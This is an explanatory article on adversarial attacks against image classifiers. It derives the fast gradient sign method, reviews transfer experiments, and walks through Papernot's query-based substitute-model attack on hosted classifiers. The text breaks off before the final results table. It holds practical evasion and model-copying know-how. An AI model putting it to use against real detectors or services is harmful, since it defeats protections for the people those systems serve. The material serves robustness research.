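# The Fast Gradient Sign Method and Black-Box Transfer Attacks from Substitute Models

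## What is an adversarial example, and what does the attacker know?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong while a person still sees the right class. In a typical case from *Lecture 11* of a university course on deep learning (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a neural network labels a photograph of a pig as an airliner after the attacker adds faint noise, which looks random to a person but has been calculated. Such inputs matter for security wherever someone gains from a wrong answer, as with malware filters or face recognition.

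Adversarial examples often fool networks other than the one they were made on. An attacker who cannot see inside a classifier (the target) can therefore build adversarial examples on their own model (the substitute) and use them against the target. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced in 2014, is a quick way to build them.

Usage of the term "adversarial example" varies. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) reports that he coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper that introduced it. He has since come to prefer a wider meaning that covers any input designed to cause a mistake, however large the alteration. He also holds that an adversarial example need not succeed. This is useful because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could ask how many of them work on a second model.

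### Classifiers, losses and two gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values and returns one score per class. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, usually rescaled from the range 0 to 255 into the range 0 to 1. In most networks, a last step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction.

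The loss measures how bad a prediction is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right class. It is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9 and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) writes the loss as J(θ, x, y), where θ is the network's parameters (its weights), x is the input and y is the right label.

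A gradient is a list of slopes, each of which gives the rate at which the loss changes as one number changes. Training holds the images fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the weights and moves the weights downhill. An attack, as Mądry and colleagues set it out, holds the weights fixed and looks for a perturbation δ, from some set Δ of permitted changes, that makes the loss as large as possible:

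max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)

An attack uses the gradient with respect to the pixels rather than the weights. For a small digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, the gradient used in training has roughly 90,000 entries and the gradient used in an attack has 784. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes either one efficiently. But it requires θ, so an attacker without the target's weights cannot directly compute the target's input gradient.

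### How large a change is

Most work defines the permitted set Δ with a norm, a measure of the size of δ. The max norm, also written L-infinity, is the largest absolute change to any single input value. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The budget, epsilon, is the largest norm that δ may have. Under the max norm, the attacker can change every pixel at once by up to epsilon each.

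If all 784 pixels of a digit image change by 0.3, the max norm of the change is 0.3 and its L2 norm is √(784 × 0.3²) = 28 × 0.3 = 8.4, which is a large distance in this space. Goodfellow compared handwritten digits, leaving out the 1s, and found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in L2. Random noise of at most 0.3 per pixel, clipped to the legal range, had an L2 norm of 4.8. An L2 limit large enough to allow that harmless noise would therefore also let an attacker turn this 4 into the 9. Under the max norm, the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart, so a limit of 0.3 allows the noise but not a change from one digit to another. This is a good reason to prefer the max norm for such images, but it doesn't apply to malware, for example, where the file has to keep working.

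How much a budget allows depends on the pixel scale and the kind of image. Digital images commonly store 8 bits per value, so the smallest step is 1/255 of the range. For photographs, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, follow common practice and allow a change of 16/255, or about 0.063, per value. The budget of 0.3 in the digit example is nearly five times as large, but it is tolerable because the pixels are almost pure black or white and the strokes stay legible. The photographs, at 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, have 150,528 values, so even the smaller budget permits a perturbation with an L2 length of about 24.

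Four collections of labelled images supply most of the evidence:

- MNIST has 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- Fashion-MNIST, which Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, built from the catalogue of the retailer Zalando, keeps MNIST's size and format but shows clothing, shoes and bags, which are harder to tell apart.
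- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles, 50,000 of them for training, according to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*.
- ImageNet usually means the 1,000-class version from 2012, for which *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives over a million training photographs, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing.

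### What the attacker has

| Access to the target | What the attacker learns | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Full parameters | The exact input gradient | Follow the gradient on the target itself |
| Queries that return scores | Probabilities for all classes, or for the top few | Estimate the gradient from changes in the scores |
| Queries that return labels | The winning class only | Search along the boundary between classes |
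| None | Nothing before the final attempt | Build examples on a substitute and send them |

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all the model's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the parameters and may or may not be able to query the model. Goodfellow complained in 2018 that papers used "black-box" for quite different levels of access. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, adds an intermediate grey-box category, which includes attackers who know the network's architecture but not its weights.

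Seeing a model's scores helps an attacker a great deal. The crudest way to use them is to change one pixel at a time and watch the probabilities, which takes at least one query per input value, or 784 for a digit and 150,528 for a photograph. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. However, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, a 2017 paper on attacks that use only labels, notes that real applications rarely reveal scores. Some commercial services return scores for only the most likely classes, a middle case that has received surprisingly little attention. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and found only one that explicitly targeted it.

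The last row of the table describes, for example, a malware author who cannot test files on the victim's scanner beforehand. Such an attacker depends almost entirely on the substitute and the data used to train it. Suya and colleagues report that in the most heavily studied version of this setting, the attacker has a substitute whose training data match the target's. They found no attack designed for someone with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although they consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice. Much of the published evidence on attackers with "no access" therefore concerns people who know a great deal about the target's training data, though nothing about its weights.

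Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts the class the attacker chose in advance. In Goodfellow's example, someone trying to get past a face-recognition door must be mistaken for a person with access, not just for any other person. Targeted attacks usually take more work. Wang and colleagues use 300 gradient steps for them and 10 for untargeted attacks.

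The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples crafted on the substitute that the target mislabels. If an attacker sends 1,000 and the target mislabels 400, the rate is 40%. Images that the target mislabels even without the perturbation also count as successes unless the experimenter removes them first, and this affects how to interpret the earliest results.

### The discovery, and the first transfer results

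Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested the widely held assumption that a tiny change to an image doesn't change a good network's answer. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm such that the network assigns l to x + r and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Because solving this exactly is hard, they instead minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l) using L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient-based optimiser, and varied the constant c to search for the smallest change that succeeded. The search was slow, and Goodfellow and colleagues later said that the computation it required had made training on such examples impractical.

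The attack in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" worked on every network and every image tested. It made AlexNet, the best-known ImageNet network of the time, label quite different photographs "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 examples. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, and on the 0-to-1 scale 0.0065 is less than two grey levels out of 255.

Szegedy and colleagues then fed the examples made on one network to others. The table gives the resulting error rates on MNIST training images, with a row for each network used to make the examples and a column for each network that received them. The "linear" models have no hidden layers and differ in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The autoencoder model is a classifier on top of a network that had learned to compress images.

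| Made on | Linear, weak decay | Linear, medium | Linear, strong | 100-100 network | 200-200 network | Autoencoder | Average L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| Linear, medium | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% | 2.8 |
| Linear, strong | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% | 3.9 |
| 100-100 network | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% | 1.6 |
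| 200-200 network | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% | 2.4 |
| *Unaltered images* | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| *Random noise* | 5% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 2.8 |

The clearest evidence of transfer is in the columns for the two networks with hidden layers, which make no errors on the unaltered images or under random noise. Examples from the 200-200 network made the 100-100 network wrong 20.3% of the time, compared with 6.6% in the other direction, so transfer is not symmetrical. Some of the larger numbers overstate transfer. The strongly regularised linear model errs on 21.2% of clean images, so several entries in its column show almost no transfer. The examples made on that model transfer best partly because they are the most distorted. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that "a relatively large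 fraction" of examples carried over, which is accurate for some cells of the table but too strong for others.

The networks may have shared weaknesses because they were trained on the same images. To test this, the same team split MNIST's 60,000 training images into two halves and trained two networks on the first half and one on the second. This time they altered test images, and each network's error on the unaltered images was about 2%. They also repeated the test with the perturbations enlarged to a distortion of 0.1, an L2 length of 2.8.

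| Made on → tested on | Smallest successful change (about 0.06) | Stretched to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100-100, first half → 123-456, first half | 26.2% | 98% |
| 123-456, first half → 100-100, first half | 6.25% | 96% |
| 100-100, first half → 100-100, second half | 5.9% | 43% |
| 100-100, second half → 100-100, first half | 8.2% | 27% |
| 123-456, first half → 100-100, second half | 5.1% | 22% |
| 100-100, second half → 123-456, first half | 8.2% | 50% |
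| *Random noise of the same size* | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

At the smallest perturbation size, transfer between the halves is small, three to six percentage points above noise. Enlarging the same perturbations raises it to between 22% and 50%, while noise of equal size still has almost no effect. The direction of the perturbation therefore carries over between networks that have no training images in common, and an attacker who wants it to work on another network should make it larger than the minimum. These experiments used small networks without convolutional layers to classify digits, but transfer also occurs between later networks. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM examples made on ResNet-50, a standard photograph classifier, fooled seven other undefended networks at rates from 11.9% to 54.6%.

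Computer security researchers had separately developed similar attacks. NIST traces evasion of linear spam filters back to 2004 and credits two groups with independently finding gradient-based attacks in 2013. The earlier of the two 2013 papers, *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, attacked malicious-PDF detectors that count keywords. The attacker could only add content, since deleting it can break a file. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Neural networks were harder to evade because their output was nearly flat over large regions, where the gradient was too small to guide the search.

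Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who did not have a copy of the target classifier. They gave this attacker 100 sample files, had the target label them, and trained a substitute on the labeled files. Attacks made with the substitute succeeded only slightly less often than attacks made with the target itself.

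## How does the fast gradient sign method build a perturbation?

An attacker who has the input gradient still has to decide how far to move each pixel. Ideally, the attacker would choose the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most, but Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss*, note that finding it is intractable. FGSM instead approximates the loss as linear near the input, so it can find the best perturbation for that approximation with a single gradient calculation.

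### Deriving the formula

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and η for the perturbation. If η is small, the loss at the altered input is approximately

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g·η

where g·η is the dot product g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ. The attacker can't affect the first term, so the task is to make the dot product as large as possible. Under the max norm, each ηᵢ can lie anywhere between −epsilon and +epsilon whatever the others do, which lets the attacker choose them one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +epsilon. If gᵢ is negative, it is −epsilon. Either way, the pixel adds epsilon·|gᵢ| to the loss. The whole perturbation is therefore

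η = epsilon · sign(g)

where sign turns each entry into +1, −1 or 0. The predicted rise in the loss is epsilon × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), which is epsilon times the L1 norm of g. For a smooth loss, the error in this prediction is of order epsilon squared, so halving epsilon cuts it to roughly a quarter.

The sign function comes from the choice of norm and has nothing to do with neural networks. Under an L2 limit, a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others. A dot product between two vectors of fixed length is largest when they point the same way, so the best perturbation is the gradient rescaled to the permitted length: η = epsilon · g/‖g‖₂. The predicted rise in the loss is epsilon times the L2 norm of g. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) gives both formulas side by side. If the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker should change only the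 pixel, or the few pixels, with the steepest slope, as *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) explains.

In practice the method has six steps:

1. Run the network forward on x and compute the loss for the right label y.
2. Run backpropagation all the way back to the input, with the weights fixed, to get g.
3. Take the sign of each entry of g.
4. Multiply by epsilon.
5. Add the result to x.
6. Clip any value that has left the legal range, such as 0 to 1.

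The original formula has no clipping step, but Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, clip every pixel value to between 0 and 1. Clipping matters for images of digits, which are mostly pure black. A black pixel can't get darker, so it stays the same when its sign is negative, and the attack changes fewer pixels than it would without clipping.

Step 1 needs the correct label. An attacker normally knows it, but one who doesn't can use the network's own prediction. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) recommends using the prediction in evaluations even when the correct label is known, because a network trained on FGSM examples can learn to infer that label from the perturbation.

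FGSM needs one call to backpropagation, whereas the L-BFGS search of 2013 needed many. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) observe in *Defense-GAN* that FGSM's designers wanted speed rather than the best possible perturbation, and add that this makes the method well suited to real-time attacks.

### An example with three pixels

Logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose it has three inputs, weights w = (2, −3, 1) and a constant term b = 0. The classifier computes the score w·x + b and predicts class +1 if the score is positive and class −1 if it is negative. The input x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.3) belongs to class +1, and its score is 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the classifier is correct. The predicted probability of class +1 is 1/(1 + e^−0.9) = 0.71, and the loss is 0.34.

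For an input of class +1, the gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.71) × w. With epsilon at 0.2, FGSM gives:

| Pixel | Weight | Old value | Loss gradient | Sign | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.58 | −1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.2 | 0.87 | +1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.29 | −1 | 0.1 |

The new score is 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.1 = −0.3, so the classifier now predicts the wrong class. The score has dropped by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, which is epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights. No other perturbation within the budget can lower the score further, because every pixel has already moved as far as allowed in the direction that lowers it.

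Goodfellow and colleagues call FGSM "exact" for logistic regression, in the sense that it finds the best perturbation available. This holds because the score is a linear function of the pixels and the loss always goes up when the score goes down. The straight-line formula still mispredicts the size of the increase, because the loss is a curved function of the score. In the example, the formula predicts a rise of 0.35, but the loss rises by 0.51, from 0.34 to 0.85. In a deep network the score is not linear in the pixels, so FGSM is no longer guaranteed to find the best perturbation.

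An attacker constrained by L2 length would instead perturb the image in the direction of the gradient. The FGSM perturbation has an L2 length of 0.35. At the same length, the L2 attacker's perturbation would lower the score by 1.30 instead of 1.2, but it would change the second pixel by 0.28, which exceeds the limit of 0.2.

*Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), the much-used documentation for the CleverHans software library of standard attacks, misprints the FGSM formula as x plus epsilon times the gradient, omitting the sign function. On the three-pixel example, that formula lowers the score only to 0.09, and the classifier still gives the right answer. The error gets worse as the classifier becomes more confident, because the gradient shrinks towards zero and the perturbation shrinks with it. With the sign function,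 each pixel moves by the full epsilon however small its gradient is, unless the gradient is exactly zero.

### Why many small changes add up

FGSM came out of an argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear. The first explanations had been that the networks are extremely non-linear, and perhaps also overfitted.

They began with a linear model and a small puzzle. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier shouldn't react to changes smaller than that. However, a linear model adds up its reactions to all the pixels. For a weight vector w, the altered input scores w·x + w·η, and the best η under the max norm is epsilon·sign(w). (The paper leaves out the epsilon at this point.) If the weights have an average size m and there are n of them, the score changes by

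epsilon · m · n

The perturbation's effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, but its max norm stays at epsilon. With enough pixels, changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

Random noise of the same size has far less effect than the FGSM perturbation. In the three-pixel example, there are eight ways to move every pixel up or down by 0.2. Their average effect on the score is zero, and only the FGSM perturbation changes the prediction. With 784 pixels whose weights all have a size of 0.05, and an epsilon of 0.25, FGSM shifts the score by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. Random changes of ±0.25 mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.35, which is smaller by a factor of √784 = 28. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the factor would be about 388.

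*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrects the assumption that the average weight m stays the same as n grows. Engineers normally start training from random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which keeps the signal at a steady strength from layer to layer. Typical weights therefore shrink like 1/√n, and the effect of the attack grows like √n rather than n. An ImageNet photograph has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit, so the corrected argument predicts about 14 times the effect, not 192. The correction also reduces the predicted effect of random noise, which typically no longer grows with n.

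Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √n growth for most standard architectures before training. In their experiments, it persisted after training but weakened with stronger regularisation, which penalises steep gradients. They also disagreed with researchers who attributed the difficulty of robust classification to the data. Those analyses assume that data can spread evenly over the input dimensions, but neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated, and more so at higher resolution. They reasoned that a higher-resolution image should be easier to classify, so if it is easier to attack instead, the fault is in the classifier.

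Deep networks are nonlinear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. The rectified linear unit, for instance, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If these parts make the whole network behave roughly linearly, a fast attack designed for linear models should also work on deep networks.

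### What the first tests found

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with full access to each network:

| Model | Images | Epsilon | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
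| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The shallow softmax model is the ten-class version of logistic regression and has no hidden layers. A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. On unaltered digits, a maxout network misclassified about 1% of the test set, and the logistic regression model misclassified 1.6% of the 3s and 7s.

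An epsilon of 0.25 is large, but people can still read the altered digits. The epsilon of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 is on a different scale because preprocessing gave the pixel values a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

Two of the rows test rival explanations. If adversarial examples came from the quirks of individual networks, averaging twelve networks should have helped, but it barely did. Using a generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to tell them apart, didn't help either. The RBF (radial basis function) network is strongly non-linear because its units respond only to inputs close to a stored centre. It got more than half the examples wrong, but it assigned almost no confidence to its wrong answers. This fits the linear explanation, but RBF networks generalise poorly, and attempts to train deep ones ended with high error even on the training images.

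The results support the linear explanation but don't prove it. An attack derived from a linear approximation greatly reduces the accuracy of deep networks, so the approximation must be at least partly accurate. But with a perturbation budget as large as 0.25, a roughly correct direction may be enough to cause those errors.

The best-known demonstration used a much smaller epsilon of 0.007. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person can see no difference between the two pictures. The sign pattern on its own looks like coloured static, with nothing a person would recognise as a gibbon, and the network labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

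The value 0.007 is the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet rescales the pixels. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow adds that he and his colleagues made the change on 32-bit numbers and that it doesn't alter the 8-bit version of the picture. The panda therefore shows that a tiny change can alter a network's classification, but the change would be lost if the picture were saved as an ordinary image file. An attacker who has to submit such a file must change pixels by at least one whole grey level. The panda is also only one example, and the network's confidence in its original classification was not especially high.

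### Where the straight line breaks

On photographs, a larger epsilon doesn't always do more damage, as it would if the score really changed in a straight line. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with Inception v3, a standard classifier of the time, using values of epsilon from 2 to 128 on the scale of 0 to 255. An epsilon of 2 cut the network's accuracy in half, and accuracy then stayed at about the same level until epsilon reached 32. Beyond that it slowly fell to almost zero at 128, by which point the noise had made the pictures unrecognisable to people too. In their other paper of that year, Kurakin and colleagues reported that FGSM produced error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for epsilon from 2 to 32.

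The gradient at x gives the right direction for a very short step. On a longer step the slopes change, and some pixels move the wrong way. In a network of rectified linear units, for example, the scores are made of flat pieces joined at creases, and FGSM uses the slope of the piece that contains x, even if the step crosses many creases.

Tramèr and colleagues compared a one-step attack closely related to FGSM with a many-step attack on 1,000 test images, using a budget of 16/256. On an ordinary Inception v3, the single step reached on average 19% of the loss that the many-step attack could find. The cosine between the two perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.13. For a linear model it would be 1. But in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions would have a cosine very close to 0, so the single step does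 find part of the right direction.

Other measurements are more favourable to the linear view. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one digit along the FGSM direction and plotted the maxout network's score for each class. The plots consist of straight segments, and the network keeps giving wrong answers over a wide range of epsilon. Goodfellow later described the same behaviour for a picture of a car, and specified that the scores behave linearly "far from the data". Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that linear predictions closely matched the damage in their experiments, which concentrated on perturbations too small to notice.

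These findings are compatible because a straight line is a good approximation for tiny steps and again far out along the path, while the bends that matter to an attacker with a budget such as 16/256 lie close to the image. Linearity probably explains why adversarial examples are so easy to find, but it doesn't accurately describe how a photograph classifier behaves across the whole permitted box.

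FGSM also leaves most of the permitted box unexplored because it changes each pixel by a fixed amount, as *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) points out. Apart from clipping and zero gradients, every FGSM example lies at a corner of the box. For a linear model, the loss is always highest at a corner, but for a deep network it may be highest elsewhere. A failed FGSM attack is therefore weak evidence that an image is safe. Guaranteeing safety would require a limit on how steep the loss can get anywhere nearby, which the gradient at x alone does not provide. Finlay and colleagues show that if no slope exceeds L, a perturbation of size epsilon can raise the loss by at most L × epsilon.

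### Choosing the wrong class, and starting from a random point

Plain FGSM is untargeted, since it pushes the loss for the right class up and leaves the wrong answer to chance. To aim at a particular class, the attacker computes the loss for that class and pushes it down, which turns the plus into a minus:

x_adv = x − epsilon · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y_target))

Kurakin and colleagues often set y_target to the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, such as an aeroplane for a picture of a dog.

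In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, this version cut the accuracy of an Inception v3 network from 78.4% to 30.8% with a budget of 2 out of 255, to 27.2% with 4 or 8, and to 29.5% with 16. The budget of 16 did slightly less damage than the budget of 8, which is another sign of the bends. These figures count any wrong answer as a success for the attacker, so they don't show how often the network chose the intended class.

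The random-start version deals with the bends directly. Tramèr and colleagues, who call it R+FGSM (Samangouei and colleagues write RAND+FGSM), first move every pixel up or down at random by a part α of the budget. They then compute the gradient at the new point and spend the rest of the budget on an ordinary FGSM step:

x′ = x + α · sign(random normal noise)

x_adv = x′ + (epsilon − α) · sign(∇J(θ, x′, y))

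The attack first moves away from the original image to avoid the sharp curvature of the loss right around it, then computes the gradient. It still needs only one gradient, and no pixel changes by more than epsilon in total.

On a linear model, this would be a waste of budget. With α at half of epsilon, the usual setting, the two moves add up for about half of the pixels and cancel for the other half. In the three-pixel example, the score would drop by 0.6 on average instead of 1.2, and only two of the eight possible random starts would change the prediction. On real networks the random start helps. Tramèr and colleagues added one to the least-likely-class attack, with a budget of 16/256 and 10,000 ImageNet images, and tested it on three networks with ordinary training:

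| Network | One step | Random start, then one step |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% |
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% |

The attack used half its perturbation budget on random noise and still raised the error rate on all three. This strongly suggests that the gradient at the image itself is a poorer guide than the gradient a short distance away. The random start helps white-box attackers, but examples made with it transfer less well to other networks.

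### What people use it for now

In 2026, researchers use FGSM mostly as a baseline and as a component of stronger attacks, which repeat the signed step several times with a smaller step size. The best known of these is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which allows perturbations of up to 16/255, FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 it was computed on 49.2% of the time, while a version with ten small steps succeeded 99.6% of the time. *SDM* (2026), which proposes a newer attack for measuring robustness, treats FGSM as the foundation of the field and PGD and its successors as stronger methods. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) also describes FGSM as a foundation for testing but relies mainly on PGD for its experiments.

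The method is used well beyond photographs because it needs only a gradient. *GENADA* (2026) uses it as a classical baseline for attacks on time-series classifiers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to systems that detect network intrusions, and *Perturbing the Phase* (2026) applies it to neural networks that compute with complex numbers.

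Some researchers also use FGSM for a first test of a defence. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) describes an image filter modelled on the electrical connections between cells in the retina. The researchers made FGSM and PGD examples on a classifier, passed them through the filter and measured how many the classifier then got right. The FGSM step was 0.015, which changed the images by about 3% in L2 norm. This is a mild test because the examples were made without taking the filter into account.

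Even a single backward pass can be too slow for some purposes. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) avoids it by estimating the gradient from a forward pass. The attacker multiplies the activations of one hidden layer by a fixed matrix to get the estimate, then adds epsilon times its sign to the input as usual. The estimated size of each slope can be rough, since FGSM uses only the sign.

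## How can an attacker train a substitute for a classifier it can only query?

Training an image classifier usually takes tens of thousands of labelled pictures, which an attacker may not have. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker can start with about a hundred pictures, make more from them, and use the target to label them all. Their attacker sees only the label the target assigns to each picture and knows neither the target's architecture nor its training data.

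### The algorithm

1. Collect a small set of seed images of the right kind, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send the target every image that has no label yet, and record the answers.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on all the labelled images.
5. Make one new image from each image in the set, add the new images to the set and return to step 3.

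After a fixed number of rounds, the attacker stops and makes adversarial examples on the substitute, for instance with FGSM.

Step 5 uses the substitute's Jacobian, a table of slopes with one row per class and one column per pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the substitute's probability for that class changes as that pixel changes. If the target gave image x the label c, the new image is

x_new = x + λ · sign(J_c(x))

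where J_c is the row for class c and λ is the step size. The reasoning is that the substitute needs more examples in the directions in which its output changes quickly.

The formula resembles FGSM but moves the image in the opposite direction. It lowers the loss for c by making the substitute more confident that the image belongs to c. The three-pixel classifier from the previous section gave x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.3) a score of 0.9. With λ at 0.1, the new image is (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) and its score is 1.5. A step the other way would lower the score to 0.3, much closer to the boundary at zero. Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, reran the method with the step in FGSM's direction.

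Papernot and colleagues found that switching the sign of λ every few rounds gave a better copy of the target. They suggested that repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of the valid range, so clipping cancels the steps. The reversed steps also place some queries nearer the boundary, which may also help.

### Why random queries fail

An attacker can't feasibly copy a classifier by querying every possible input, because a digit image has 784 pixels with 256 grey levels each, which makes about 10^1888 possible images. Papernot and colleagues tried querying with Gaussian noise instead, but the substitutes learned nothing useful, probably because noise doesn't look like digits. The label a classifier gives to noise reveals little about where it separates 4s from 9s. The 2026 rerun supports this explanation. A substitute that agreed with its target on 96% of test digits agreed on only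 60% of random-noise images, so agreement on one kind of image is a poor guide to agreement on the other.

The attacker needs a substitute whose decision boundaries are close to the target's around real images, because a perturbation that crosses one boundary will then probably cross the other. The substitute doesn't have to be very accurate. Papernot and colleagues designed the new images to bring the boundaries close together, and they found that the signs of the two models' gradients were correlated.

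### Attacks on MetaMind's classifier and on traffic signs

MetaMind was a company that trained neural networks automatically on data its customers uploaded. The researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST training images and, 36 hours later, had access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They could query it but didn't know its architecture or how the company had trained it.

They tried two sets of seeds. One had 150 images from the MNIST test set. The other had 100 digits that they drew by hand on a laptop trackpad, to make sure that the attack didn't depend on having images from the same collection as the target's training data. With λ at 0.1, the substitutes' accuracy on MNIST test images grew as follows:

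| Round | Labelled images, MNIST seeds | Accuracy | Labelled images, hand-drawn seeds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 24.86% | 100 | 18.70% |
| 1 | 300 | 41.37% | 200 | 19.89% |
| 2 | 600 | 65.38% | 400 | 29.79% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 74.86% | 800 | 36.87% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 80.36% | 1,600 | 40.64% |
| 5 | 4,800 | 79.18% | 3,200 | 56.95% |
| 6 | 9,600 | 81.20% | 6,400 | 67.00% |

Both final substitutes are poor digit classifiers. Even so, when the researchers ran FGSM on them with an epsilon of 0.3, MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the examples from the first substitute and 78.72% of those from the second, compared with about 5% of the unaltered images. At an epsilon of 0.25, the classifier labelled 89% of the 3s as 8s, and at larger values it labelled most digits as 4 or 8, so an attacker who wanted some other wrong answer would have had much less success.

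The traffic-sign test used 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of 43 kinds of German road sign, and the researchers trained the target themselves. Three substitutes, each started from 500 or 1,000 seeds, gave transfer rates of 64.24% to 69.03% at an epsilon of 0.3. This epsilon is probably not comparable with the one for digits, because the researchers had divided the pixel values by their standard deviation. That standard deviation is at most 0.5 for values between 0 and 1, so the change would be at most 0.15 of the pixel range. Doubling 1,000 seeds six times takes 64,000 labels, more than the 35,000 images in the target's own training set.

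### The Amazon and Google classifiers

The best-known results are for models hosted by Amazon and Google. The researchers again uploaded MNIST, let each service train a classifier, and then attacked it with an epsilon of 0.3, using either a deep network or a logistic regression as the substitute. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that each hosted model mislabelled.

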